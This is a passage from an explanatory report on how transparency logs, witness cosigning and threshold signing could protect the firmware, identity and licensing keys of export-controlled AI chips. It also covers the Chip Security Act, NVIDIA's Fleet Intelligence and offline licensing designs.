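2. The operator joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h₁₋₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and so on. This gives four hashes.
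3. The operator does the same with those four to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈, and then with those two to get a single hash, the root.
4. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is the tree head.

Changing any entry changes the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈, which form a proof of inclusion. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with the other three hashes in the right order and compares the result with the root in the tree head. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which is small enough to include with a firmware file.

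A consistency proof shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Suppose someone saved the tree head when the log had four entries and the root was h₁₋₄. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator supplies h₅₋₈, and that person checks that H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) equals the new root. The check fails if the operator has changed or removed any of the first four entries. Other tree sizes may need a few more hashes.

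Neither proof shows that an entry is true or that the firmware is safe, so someone has to read the log. The manufacturer has the most to gain from reading it, because if every chip relied on the log, the manufacturer could find in it any release signed with a stolen copy of its key.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can create a split view by keeping two trees, showing the public one that contains only genuine releases and the victim one that also contains rogue firmware. Each tree is consistent with itself, so all the victim's checks pass. A thief who has the log's signing key can also create a split view without the operator's knowledge.

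The victim would discover the fraud by comparing tree heads with other people, because the roots would differ. But an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can prevent the comparison, and the owner of a governed chip has the same control over the chip's connection.

Witnesses solve this problem by comparing tree heads in advance. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new tree head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting histories. A chip can check the witnesses' signatures offline.

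The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) explain in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that if at most f out of 3f + 1 witnesses are dishonest, requiring 2f + 1 signatures rules out a split view, in which different users see different logs. With ten witnesses, of whom at most three are dishonest, any two groups of seven share at least four members. At least one honest witness would therefore have to sign both versions of the log, which it would refuse to do. Two groups of six might share only two members, who could both be dishonest. Requiring four signatures would guarantee that at least one honest witness had seen the firmware, but not that everyone was seeing the same log.

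### Thousands of witnesses with CoSi

Syta and colleagues wanted groups of witnesses so large that no thief or government could control enough of them. Their protocol, CoSi, combines all the witnesses' signatures into one. Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = xᵢG, where G is a fixed public point, as in FROST.

1. The log operator announces a signing round. The message passes down a tree of witnesses, each of whom forwards it to several others.
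2. Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and computes Vᵢ = vᵢG. Witnesses add up the values from those below them before passing the sum upwards, so the operator receives the total V.
3. The operator computes c = H(V, S), where S is the statement to be signed, and sends c and S down the tree.
4. Each witness returns rᵢ = vᵢ − cxᵢ. These values are again added up on the way, and the operator receives their total r.

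The signature is (c, r). The verifier adds up the public keys to get X, computes rG + cX, which should equal V, and checks that hashing the result with S gives c. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them. The verifier leaves their public keys out of X and decides whether enough witnesses remain.

In tests, 8,192 witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average, and the largest test had 33,825 witnesses. The signature is less than 100 bytes when nearly all witnesses take part. If many are missing, the list of missing witnesses makes it longer, up to about 1,100 bytes for 8,192 witnesses. The witnesses were programs on 32 computers, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip. The results show that the protocol can handle thousands of witnesses, but they don't show whether anyone could recruit thousands of independent organisations.

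CoSi came without a security proof. In *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker who runs several signing sessions at once can forge a collective signature. The attacker waits for an honest witness's values from step 2 in every session before choosing the remaining values. FROST's binding factors prevent this kind of attack, but CoSi has no equivalent. In a log, the attacker could forge a collective signature on a false tree head.

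Drijvers and colleagues estimated that the attack takes about 2⁶² steps with 15 simultaneous sessions, which is feasible on a modern computing cluster, and fewer than 2⁴⁵ steps with 127 sessions. *On the (in)security of ROS* (2020) then described a much faster method for attackers who can open more sessions. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) improved that method and used 192 sessions to break a related type of signature in a few seconds, but they did not test CoSi.

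Drijvers and colleagues proposed mBCJ as a replacement for CoSi. It has a security proof and let 16,384 signers sign in about two seconds. Later analysis found a problem with mBCJ too, although the problem does not contradict the original proof. Witnesses could instead use BLS signatures, which take a single round and so leave no half-finished sessions to exploit. CoSi can also be secure under certain conditions if witnesses take part in only one session at a time.

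A chipmaker can avoid the problem by using fewer witnesses and collecting an ordinary signature from each. Syta and colleagues found this method faster than CoSi for small groups and practical up to about 256 witnesses. Fifteen signatures take up 960 bytes with Ed25519 and about 69 kB with ML-DSA-87, which is still a small addition to a firmware file.

### Ford's argument about secret updates

*Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Ford, 2016) applies this idea to the dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone. Suppose iPhones accepted only software that enough witnesses had countersigned, and a government secretly ordered Apple to sign a modified version of iOS 11.2.1 for one phone. Apple would have to show the file to the witnesses, who would notice two different files with the same version number. If Apple changed the number, the witnesses would notice a signed version that hardly anyone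 had received. Security researchers could then compare the file with the normal release.

The witnesses could include other companies, civil liberties groups, large customers and foreign governments. A secrecy order to Apple would not bind witnesses in other countries.

Ford argued that checking a log after installation is not enough, because modified software can switch off the check and an attacker who holds the device can keep it offline. He also pointed out that an attacker could defeat Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, by controlling one certificate authority and two log servers. Witness signatures increase the number of keys an attacker needs, and the device checks these signatures before running the software.

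Ford's proposal has limits, some of which he acknowledged. Witnesses usually can't tell whether a file contains a backdoor, especially if the source code is secret, so a company could put one in the standard release and send it openly to everyone. Even a source code review might miss it. Ford responded that anyone who hides a backdoor in a public release risks discovery at any time, but he also noted that such flaws can go unnoticed for years.

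A public release can also target one device. The firmware that every customer receives could contain a hidden instruction to report a false location if the chip's serial number is 1001. The log would show nothing unusual, so researchers would have to find the instruction in the code. Changing a setting on a single chip might also leave no trace in the log, unless the chip measures its settings and the verifier checks them.

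Researchers also need the firmware file, because they can't examine the firmware from its hash alone. Witnesses should confirm that the file is available before they sign. If the manufacturer wants to keep its firmware secret, the witnesses could at least store a copy for later investigation.

Finally, a public log deters only someone who needs secrecy. The FBI's order to Apple was public from the first day, so a log would not have stopped it.

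### Three places to enforce logging

A remote verifier, a chip's boot code, or the software that installs updates can require proof that firmware is in the log. Someone who has stolen the firmware-signing key faces a different obstacle in each case.

If the boot code requires proof that firmware is in the public log, the chip will not run rogue firmware until it is logged. Even an owner with physical access can't bypass this check without finding a flaw in the chip. But if the log accepts any file with a valid signature, a thief who has the signing key can submit rogue firmware, obtain the proof and run it. The manufacturer will see the entry and can begin revoking the key, but the chip may already be running the rogue firmware.

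The log's operator can make a stolen signing key harder to misuse by restricting who may add entries. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that Google separates publishing to its log from signing, so a thief needs more than the signing key. A government order to Google could cover both steps.

Enforcement in boot code also makes the witnesses hard to replace. Their public keys, or a hash of them, have to be in the chip from the start. Syta and colleagues expected a list of witnesses to last three years or more and to change through software updates, but a chip's boot code and fuses may have to last ten years. If too many witnesses shut down, the chip can't accept any new firmware, including security fixes.

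Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could accept an update with few or no witness signatures if its user unlocks it and installs the update by hand. This would be a mistake on a governed chip, because the owner could use the exception to install rogue firmware.

A proof of inclusion in the log never expires, so it does not stop an owner from returning to old firmware with a known flaw. To prevent that, the chip still needs a minimum version number in its fuses.

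Update software is easier to change than boot code. Checking the log in the update software protects against an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's update channel, but not against someone who controls the server and can bypass the installer.

A remote verifier can require proof that the firmware hash in an attestation is in the log. This works with chips already sold if the log records the hash the chip measures, which may differ from the hash of the whole file. As with any list of approved hashes, rogue firmware still runs but fails attestation. The verifier should require reference values to be logged too, so that neither the manufacturer nor someone who has stolen the signing key can give one regulator a special manifest without others seeing it.

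| Where the check takes place | What a thief with the firmware-signing key can still do | Main way around the check | Possible on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Run rogue firmware after exposing it in the log | A flaw in the boot code | No |
| Update software | Run unlogged firmware on machines the thief controls | Bypassing the installer | Usually |
| Remote verifier | Run unlogged firmware, but not pass attestation with it | Running approved firmware whenever the verifier asks | Yes |

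None of these checks exposes a chip invented with the provisioning CA key.

### Logs of device certificates

To expose such chips, a manufacturer can log the identity certificate of every chip it makes. For a log of 100,000 certificates, a proof of inclusion needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

A public certificate log has little effect if verifiers check only the certificate chain, because a thief who has the manufacturer's signing key will leave the false certificates out of the log. If verifiers also require proof of inclusion, the thief has to log each false certificate, and the manufacturer can find it by comparing the log with its production records.

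Website certificates show how much this depends on enforcement. Chrome has required evidence of logging for new certificates since 2018, so a certificate authority that skips the logs can't issue certificates that work in Chrome. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits Certificate Transparency with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates. But browsers usually accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate, which is why Ford's attacker needs the keys of two logs. Verifiers of AI chips can avoid this weakness by requiring a proof of inclusion and a tree head signed by witnesses.

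The messaging service Signal introduced a comparable system in August 2026. Signal's server tells each user which public key belongs to a contact, so a compromised server could substitute an attacker's key. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes a system that checks whether everyone sees the same key for the same phone number or username. According to *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026), the system has three auditors, and the security company Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch.

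A log for chips could link serial numbers to identity keys in the same way, so a second key for accelerator 1001 would stand out. Signal's users have a reason to check that nobody has replaced their keys, but the owner of a governed chip may want a false key, so the regulator has to monitor the log rather than rely on the owner to do it.

A log is less effective when a government orders the manufacturer to certify a chip that doesn't exist, because the manufacturer can log that certificate like any other. Even if outsiders counted the certificates, the manufacturer could easily attribute one extra certificate among 100,000 to a chip that failed testing after it was certified.

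The log is especially useful after the provisioning CA key leaks. A thief can backdate a certificate but can't add it to a tree whose head witnesses have already signed. If witnesses signed a tree head covering 80,000 certificates on 1 March and the key leaked on 10 March, verifiers can keep accepting those 80,000 and reject later ones until the manufacturer has checked them. If nobody knows when the leak happened, verifiers can choose an earlier tree head, but the manufacturer will then have to recheck more genuine chips.

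Manufacturers may object that the log reveals how many chips they make and when. They could instead log a hash of each certificate combined with random data, which would hide the serial numbers but not the number of entries. Outsiders could then no longer find duplicate serial numbers, so the regulator would need the underlying certificates to check for them.

### Logs already in use

Google logs Pixel phone software and some other Android software. Apple logs the software of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. Sigstore and Sigsum are open-source projects that other developers can use, and Microsoft has a service called Signing Transparency.

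| System | What the log records | Who watches it | Who checks the log before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel system images | Name and digest of each factory image | Outside parties check that the log only grows | The phone's owner, using a computer |
| Google apps and Android modules | Hash, name and version of each file | Anyone; Google plans to add a public witness network | The phone's owner or a researcher, using a computer |
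| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of the server software | Outside researchers | The user's device, before it sends data |
| Sigstore | Software signatures and signers' identities | Developers looking for signatures made in their names | The program that verifies the software |
| Sigsum | Signed checksums | Witnesses and the owners of the signing keys | The program that verifies the file, even offline |
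| Microsoft Signing Transparency | Signatures on software | Customers and auditors | Customers who verify the receipts |

Google introduced the Pixel log in 2023. It covers factory images for the Pixel 6 and later phones, and each entry includes a digest that the phone can report. To check a phone, its owner connects it to a computer, reads the digest and runs a program that verifies the proof of inclusion. In the simple version, the phone's operating system reports the digest, so a modified system could report the digest of an approved image. Google recommends a fuller procedure for people who want the highest confidence.

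Android Authority's *Here's your most detailed look yet at how Android 17 OS verification* (2026) describes an easier check that Google was testing in June 2026. The owner scans QR codes with the phone and a second, trusted device, then compares the hashes they display.

In 2026, Google extended its logging to its own Android apps and to operating system modules that it updates separately. Google promises in *Evolving Verifiable Trust* that if a Google-signed app released after 1 May 2026 isn't in the log, Google did not intend to release it. Google is also working to include apps from other developers, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026).

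*Binaries Under Doormats*, by davek, a co-author of Google's announcement, lists secret legal orders as a threat and argues that full transparency makes covert distribution "infeasible". That claim is too strong while checking the log is voluntary, because someone could send a modified app to a person who never checks. The post also calls the log "independently witnessed", but Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* still describes the connection to a public witness network as a plan. Outside parties can already monitor the log, but this protects a user against a split view only if those parties see the same tree head as the user.

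Apple's system comes closer to what a regulator would need. A user's device asks the server for an attestation and sends data only if the server's software is in the log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but promised only to do so within 90 days of logging it. A server could therefore run a harmful version for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Apple controls the software on the user's device that performs the check, too. Without naming Apple, davek calls transparency for cloud services "security theater" if it doesn't extend to the user's device, though Google competes with Apple in this area.

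Sigstore is designed for software developers. It issues a certificate that links a signing key to an identity, such as an email address, and expires within minutes. It then logs the signature. Developers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. In 2025, the project released a redesigned log, Rekor v2, which is cheaper to run.

Sigsum would be easier to adapt to a chip's boot code. A developer sends the log a file's signed checksum and receives a proof of inclusion with a tree head that witnesses have countersigned. The developer distributes this proof with the file, so a device can check it without a network connection. The log doesn't store the file, so a chipmaker would have to publish its firmware elsewhere.

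In November 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of Signing Transparency, a service that logs software signatures and returns receipts that customers can verify. It follows the approach of SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF working group that has designed a common architecture for such services. Under this architecture, a company signs a statement about a product, and a log operator checks it against the log's rules, records it and issues a receipt. A chipmaker could use the same process for reference values, and its customers could verify the receipts with standard software.

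Microsoft runs its log in a protected enclave to make tampering harder, even for its own staff. Customers who rely on the enclave also rely on the processor manufacturer's keys. If the log covered that manufacturer's own firmware, a compromised key could undermine both the firmware and the evidence that no one had tampered with the log. Witnesses who verify the log on another manufacturer's hardware would reduce the dependence on those keys.

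## Who should hold the keys of governed AI chips

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor stocks of them. According to The Standard, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

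A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill.

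Whoever holds the keys used for a location check can defeat it. Who should hold them depends on which governments have to trust the chips and what the chips do when a check fails.

### Which measures depend on NVIDIA's keys

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act allows three methods: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals a chip sends to report its position when it connects. Inspections and sworn statements need no keys in the chip. MIT Technology Review, which Infobae cites, considers signals the hardest method to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found them the cheapest. Chipmakers may therefore prefer signals, which depend most on their keys.

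One way to use signals is to measure delay. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known location sends the chip a request, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 3,750 km from Shanghai, so a round trip between them takes at least 37 milliseconds. If the server receives an answer within 10 milliseconds, the answer came from no more than about 1,000 km away.

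No key can make a signal travel faster, so this method stops an owner who forwards the request to a genuine chip in a distant country. It doesn't stop an owner who moves the chip and leaves behind a computer that signs with the chip's extracted identity key, or with an invented identity certified by a stolen provisioning CA key. The delay shows roughly where the key is, but only the manufacturer's certificate is evidence that the key is inside a real chip.

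On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company did not say when the requirement would start, which generations of chip it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

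NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a cloud service it runs, which receives data about GPUs from a program on the customer's server. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the program also collects signed measurements, which NVIDIA's online verification service checks once a day or on request. In NVIDIA's description, the signatures cover the GPU's identity and firmware, not its location. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without attestation.

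An auditor who relies on the result therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip's certificate, the list of approved firmware, the verdict and the servers that time the signals. The auditor also relies on the cloud company, because it runs the program and can download the reports. It would be safer for the Commerce Department to request the original attestations with its own nonce, check them itself and keep its own record of which chips NVIDIA exported.

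Fleet Intelligence cannot find a chip whose owner never installs it. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the tool gives NVIDIA no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that NVIDIA could see whether its chips appeared in prohibited regions. The data goes to a service that NVIDIA runs, so the two accounts may differ over what NVIDIA is allowed to look at. Under either account, the tool cannot locate a server that reports nothing. On the day of NVIDIA's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that it had shipped the servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. To catch a case like that, the regulator needs to know which exported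 chips have stopped reporting.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Before the Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster planned similar rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

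| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Which keys it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Reportedly in the final defence bill, which Congress has not passed | None for inspections and sworn statements; the chip's identity key and the provisioning CA key for authenticated signals |
| Fleet Intelligence | Announced as compulsory for some cloud companies outside the United States | The chip's identity key and NVIDIA's provisioning CA, reference-value and verification-service keys, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
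| Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | A licence-signing key, and the firmware-signing key if firmware checks the licence |

### How offline licensing works

Foster's plan resembles offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie estimated that existing chips with common security features could support it within a year.

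A licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the steps in which a chip works. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 2 GHz completes two billion cycles a second, so this licence would last just under six days.

1. The chip starts up and checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The firmware looks for an unused licence in memory that keeps its contents without power. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
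3. The firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used, and that the allowance is reasonable.
4. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
5. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

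The chip needs no network connection for any of this. An owner with chips on an isolated network could email the regulator a list of identifiers and copy the licences across by hand. Turning a chip off wastes the rest of its current licence.

Step 5 is the hardest to protect. If the owner can rewrite the memory, they can restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one for each licence, each licence has to last 18 days on average for the chip to last five years. Every restart uses up a fuse early.

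Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and send it to the regulator to sign. The owner then can't reuse an old licence or save licences for later, but needs a new signature from the regulator after every restart.

If chip owners can save licences for later, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new ones only after seeing an attestation that the chip has used the old ones. An owner who extracted the chip's key could forge that attestation, so a system with a separate licence-signing key still depends partly on the attestation keys.

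### Two thirds of the regulators

Anyone with the regulator's private key can issue a licence for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. Under a two-thirds rule with nine regulators, a thief would need six keys.

A thief with the manufacturer's key does not need any of the nine regulators' keys. The regulators' public keys are stored in firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the thief can replace them or remove the licence check altogether. Petrie recognises this danger, and adds that an attacker might instead persuade an employee to build in a backdoor. If each of the ten keys had an independent 5% chance of leaking, thieves would almost never collect six regulators' keys, but the manufacturer's key would still leak 5% of the time. Attestation offers little protection, because the owner of a smuggled chip can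 run it without passing attestation.

Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to write than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some gaming cards in 2021. In March 2021, NVIDIA released a driver for developers that mistakenly removed the limit from one model. A year later, thieves who had hacked the company demanded that it remove the limit from its other cards. A licence check would attract similar trouble, and removing one from data-centre chips would be worth far more.

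The two-thirds rule becomes useful if the regulators also have to sign the firmware that contains the check, or if fixed circuits check licences against keys in the fuses. A manufacturer cannot add either to chips it has already sold. Petrie sees the firmware version as a first step towards a hardware version, which he thought new chips could have in two to four years. Until then, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key remains a single point of failure, no matter how many regulators sign the licences.

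Licences also need far more signatures than firmware does. If 100,000 chips each need a licence every six days, the regulators must issue about 17,000 a day, which takes about 100,000 signatures under a six-of-nine rule. Nobody could review these by hand, so the keys would have to be on automated, networked systems. A regulator that used LMS with Caliptra's limit of 32,768 signatures would exhaust its key in two or three days. The regulators could instead sign one daily list of all approved chips, but then an intruder would only have to get a chip onto the list.

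If co-signers refuse to sign new firmware, chips keep running the old version, but if regulators refuse to sign licences, chips stop. Under a six-of-nine rule, four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign, while six would be needed to license a smuggled one. Under a five-of-nine rule, either would take five regulators, which seems better for a country that worries as much about losing its computing power as about smuggling.

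### Rules that can change after sale

A licence controls only whether a chip may run. Petrie and others have since proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, to enforce more detailed rules. A separate processor, sealed with the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor how the owner used the accelerator and enforce limits, such as a cap on the size of a training run. The design is meant to be open source, with rules that can be updated.

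Updatable rules make the new processor more useful, but they also make its update key more dangerous, because whoever controls the key can raise a limit until it has no effect or lower it until the chip is useless. A designer could build some limits on updates into fixed circuits, such as a minimum amount of computing that no update can take away. This would make the key less attractive to a saboteur, but it would also prevent a regulator from stopping the chip completely in an emergency.

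*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent vote on whether it receives a signed compute licence. They would vote by spending a special currency to support or oppose the agent. The formula gives more weight to the number of supporters than to how much each one spends, and a separate safety limit caps the compute allowance. This spreads the decision across many people, but the licence still needs a signature. Unless several independent parties hold shares of the key, one keyholder could sign a licence for an agent that voters had rejected.

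### One rule in three settings

Suppose a new chip runs firmware only if the manufacturer and enough outside signers have signed it, and the file comes with proof that it is in a public log. The table applies this rule to one state that controls its exports, an alliance of five countries, and a treaty between two rivals, A and B, where the manufacturer is in A.

| Setting | Outside signatures required | Who could get rogue firmware signed | Who could block a fix |
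|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 2 of 3, all in that state | The state's government, or a thief with the manufacturer's key and two others | The manufacturer, or any two outside signers |
| Alliance | 3 of 5, one signer in each country | The manufacturer's home government with two allies, or a thief with the manufacturer's key and three others | The manufacturer, or any three outside signers |
| Rivals | 4 of 5: two chosen by A, two by B and one neutral | A's government with the neutral signer and one of B's signers | The manufacturer, or any two outside signers, so either side alone |

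If only one state verifies the chips, the likely thieves of the signing keys are smugglers and foreign intelligence agencies. The US government can compel NVIDIA and all three outside signers, but it has no reason to deceive itself when it is also the verifier. The country where a chip is located can put pressure on the data centre's owner, who may be able to extract the chip's identity key. The manufacturer might refuse or delay a fix that hurts its sales. According to Eastland, NVIDIA led a 2025 lobbying campaign that kept an earlier chip export measure out of the defence bill.

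Requiring two outside signers makes theft harder, because a thief needs three keys instead of one. But a smuggler who only has to fake a location would do better to attack the chip's identity, which the rule doesn't protect. The state should also log the certificate of every exported chip, register each chip's identity key before export, and inspect the site when a chip stops responding. It can do all of this with existing chips.

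A foreign buyer gains much less because all the signers have to obey the same government. The buyer's main protection is therefore a log with witnesses outside the United States, which can expose a secret update but not a hidden function sent to every customer.

An alliance could hold the keys jointly. Suppose the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each appoint a signer, and three of the five must sign. Washington could order NVIDIA and the American signer to approve rogue firmware, but it would still need signers from two other countries. This gives the allies a reason to accept governed chips in their own data centres. The protection is weaker if the allies' intelligence agencies cooperate.

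A country may refuse to sign for economic reasons. Chinese companies have rented computing power in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, according to The Standard. If countries that earn money from these rentals held three of the five signatures, they could delay a fix that made the rentals easier to detect.

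The manufacturer can still block a fix on its own, or go out of business. The boot code could therefore accept firmware without the manufacturer's signature if all five outside signers approve it. This adds a small risk, because a thief who stole all five keys, each in a different country, would no longer need the manufacturer's. The signers would also need a copy of the manufacturer's source code and build tools to write a fix.

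Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty to limit AI training and use governed chips to check on each other. Each government may try to steal the other's keys, compel its own companies and refuse any release that helps the other side. A's government can order the manufacturer to sign, so B depends on the outside signers.

A three-of-five rule would not protect B. A controls two outside signers and needs only the neutral one to release firmware without B's consent, which makes the neutral signer the most valuable target in the system. Requiring four signatures solves this, because A then also needs one of B's signers. But either side can then block any release by telling its two signers to refuse. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because any rule that stops A from releasing firmware without B's consent also lets B block A's releases.

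The treaty must specify in advance what happens if B finds a flaw that lets it hide a training run and its signers refuse the fix. For example, both sides could stop accepting attestations from the flawed version 30 days after the flaw is discovered. All chips running that version, including B's, would then count as unverified, and the two sides would have to rely on inspections until they agreed on a fix. B could still cheat during the 30 days, but it could not secretly keep the advantage after that.

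The firmware rule doesn't stop A from ordering the manufacturer to certify chips that don't exist or omit real ones from its records. Each side would therefore have to record the identity keys of the other's chips during physical inspections. The rule also doesn't stop A from ordering the manufacturer to use the debug key. Treaty chips should have debug ports that are permanently closed or that open only with the same four signatures.

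B also has to worry about hidden functions in the chips' circuits, which firmware signatures cannot reveal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification that would let B depend less on the manufacturer. Only one uses functions built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. B could build its own monitoring devices for A's data centres, using its own keys, and A could inspect the devices before they were installed. A would then have to defeat B's devices as well as misuse the manufacturer's keys.

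### Keys that can stop chips

A key that can stop chips attracts people who want to stop them. With offline licensing, an attacker can do this without the key by preventing the regulator from using it, for example by knocking out its signing servers. If 100,000 chips have six-day licences that expire at evenly spread times, about 17,000 chips stop each day, and all have stopped within six days of the outage. A foreign government could cause such an outage during a crisis, or it could happen by accident if the regulator's HSMs failed.

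The licence-signing key is meant only to permit use, but someone who steals it might also be able to stop individual chips. In Petrie's design, a chip accepts only licences with a higher number than the last one, so a forged licence with an extremely high number would make the chip reject every genuine licence that followed. The attacker would have to deliver the forged licence to the chip, and a designer can prevent the attack by having the chip reject large jumps in the number.

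The owner can keep a reserve of licences for emergencies. A 90-day reserve would give the regulator that long to recover from an attack, but it would also let a smuggled chip run for 90 days after the regulator stopped licensing it, unless someone other than the owner held the reserve. In an allied country, the government could hold it. A rival country would want to hold the reserve itself, and the regulator could not then stop the chips quickly.

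A thief with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key can already disable its chips, including those that don't need licences. Malicious firmware could stop a chip from computing, or burn fuses to make the damage permanent. Requiring firmware to carry signatures from outside the manufacturer therefore also protects owners who face no restrictions.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the Act's location-check requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that mandatory location functions would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that use them.

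The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that NVIDIA itself has called software-based location checks technically feasible, and that prototypes already run on the H100. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for proof at global scale before any requirement takes effect, arguing that nobody can provide that proof without deploying the technology. Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

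NVIDIA's November announcement that it plans to impose location checks on some customers has weakened the objection about feasibility. The plan is evidence that the checks work when the data centre cooperates, but much weaker evidence that they would withstand an owner who opens the server and tries to extract keys.

The security objection to the Act has some merit. A new location function adds code that could contain flaws, and a record of where a country's AI chips are would interest its enemies. But Infobae notes that the Act would not allow anyone to disable a chip. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable GPUs or change how they work either, which Jacobs attributes to fears about backdoors and kill switches. NVIDIA has also published the source code of the program that customers install.

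The objection is much stronger against compulsory licences. In response, Petrie proposes letting licences expire instead of giving the regulator remote control, and he thinks most owners would prefer this. The chip then has no shutdown command that an intruder could send. Cutting off a chip takes days, and the owner has warning and can appeal.

Even so, the owner needs the regulator's continued consent. China's internet regulator, which questioned NVIDIA about the H20, would probably see little difference between a shutdown command and a licence that Washington could decline to renew. Expiring licences therefore suit export controls best, because the buyer accepts the regulator's authority as a condition of sale. In an alliance, they would be acceptable only if each country held a reserve of licences or no small group of signers could withhold them. Rivals should probably not use them, because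 each would give the other a way to stop its computers.
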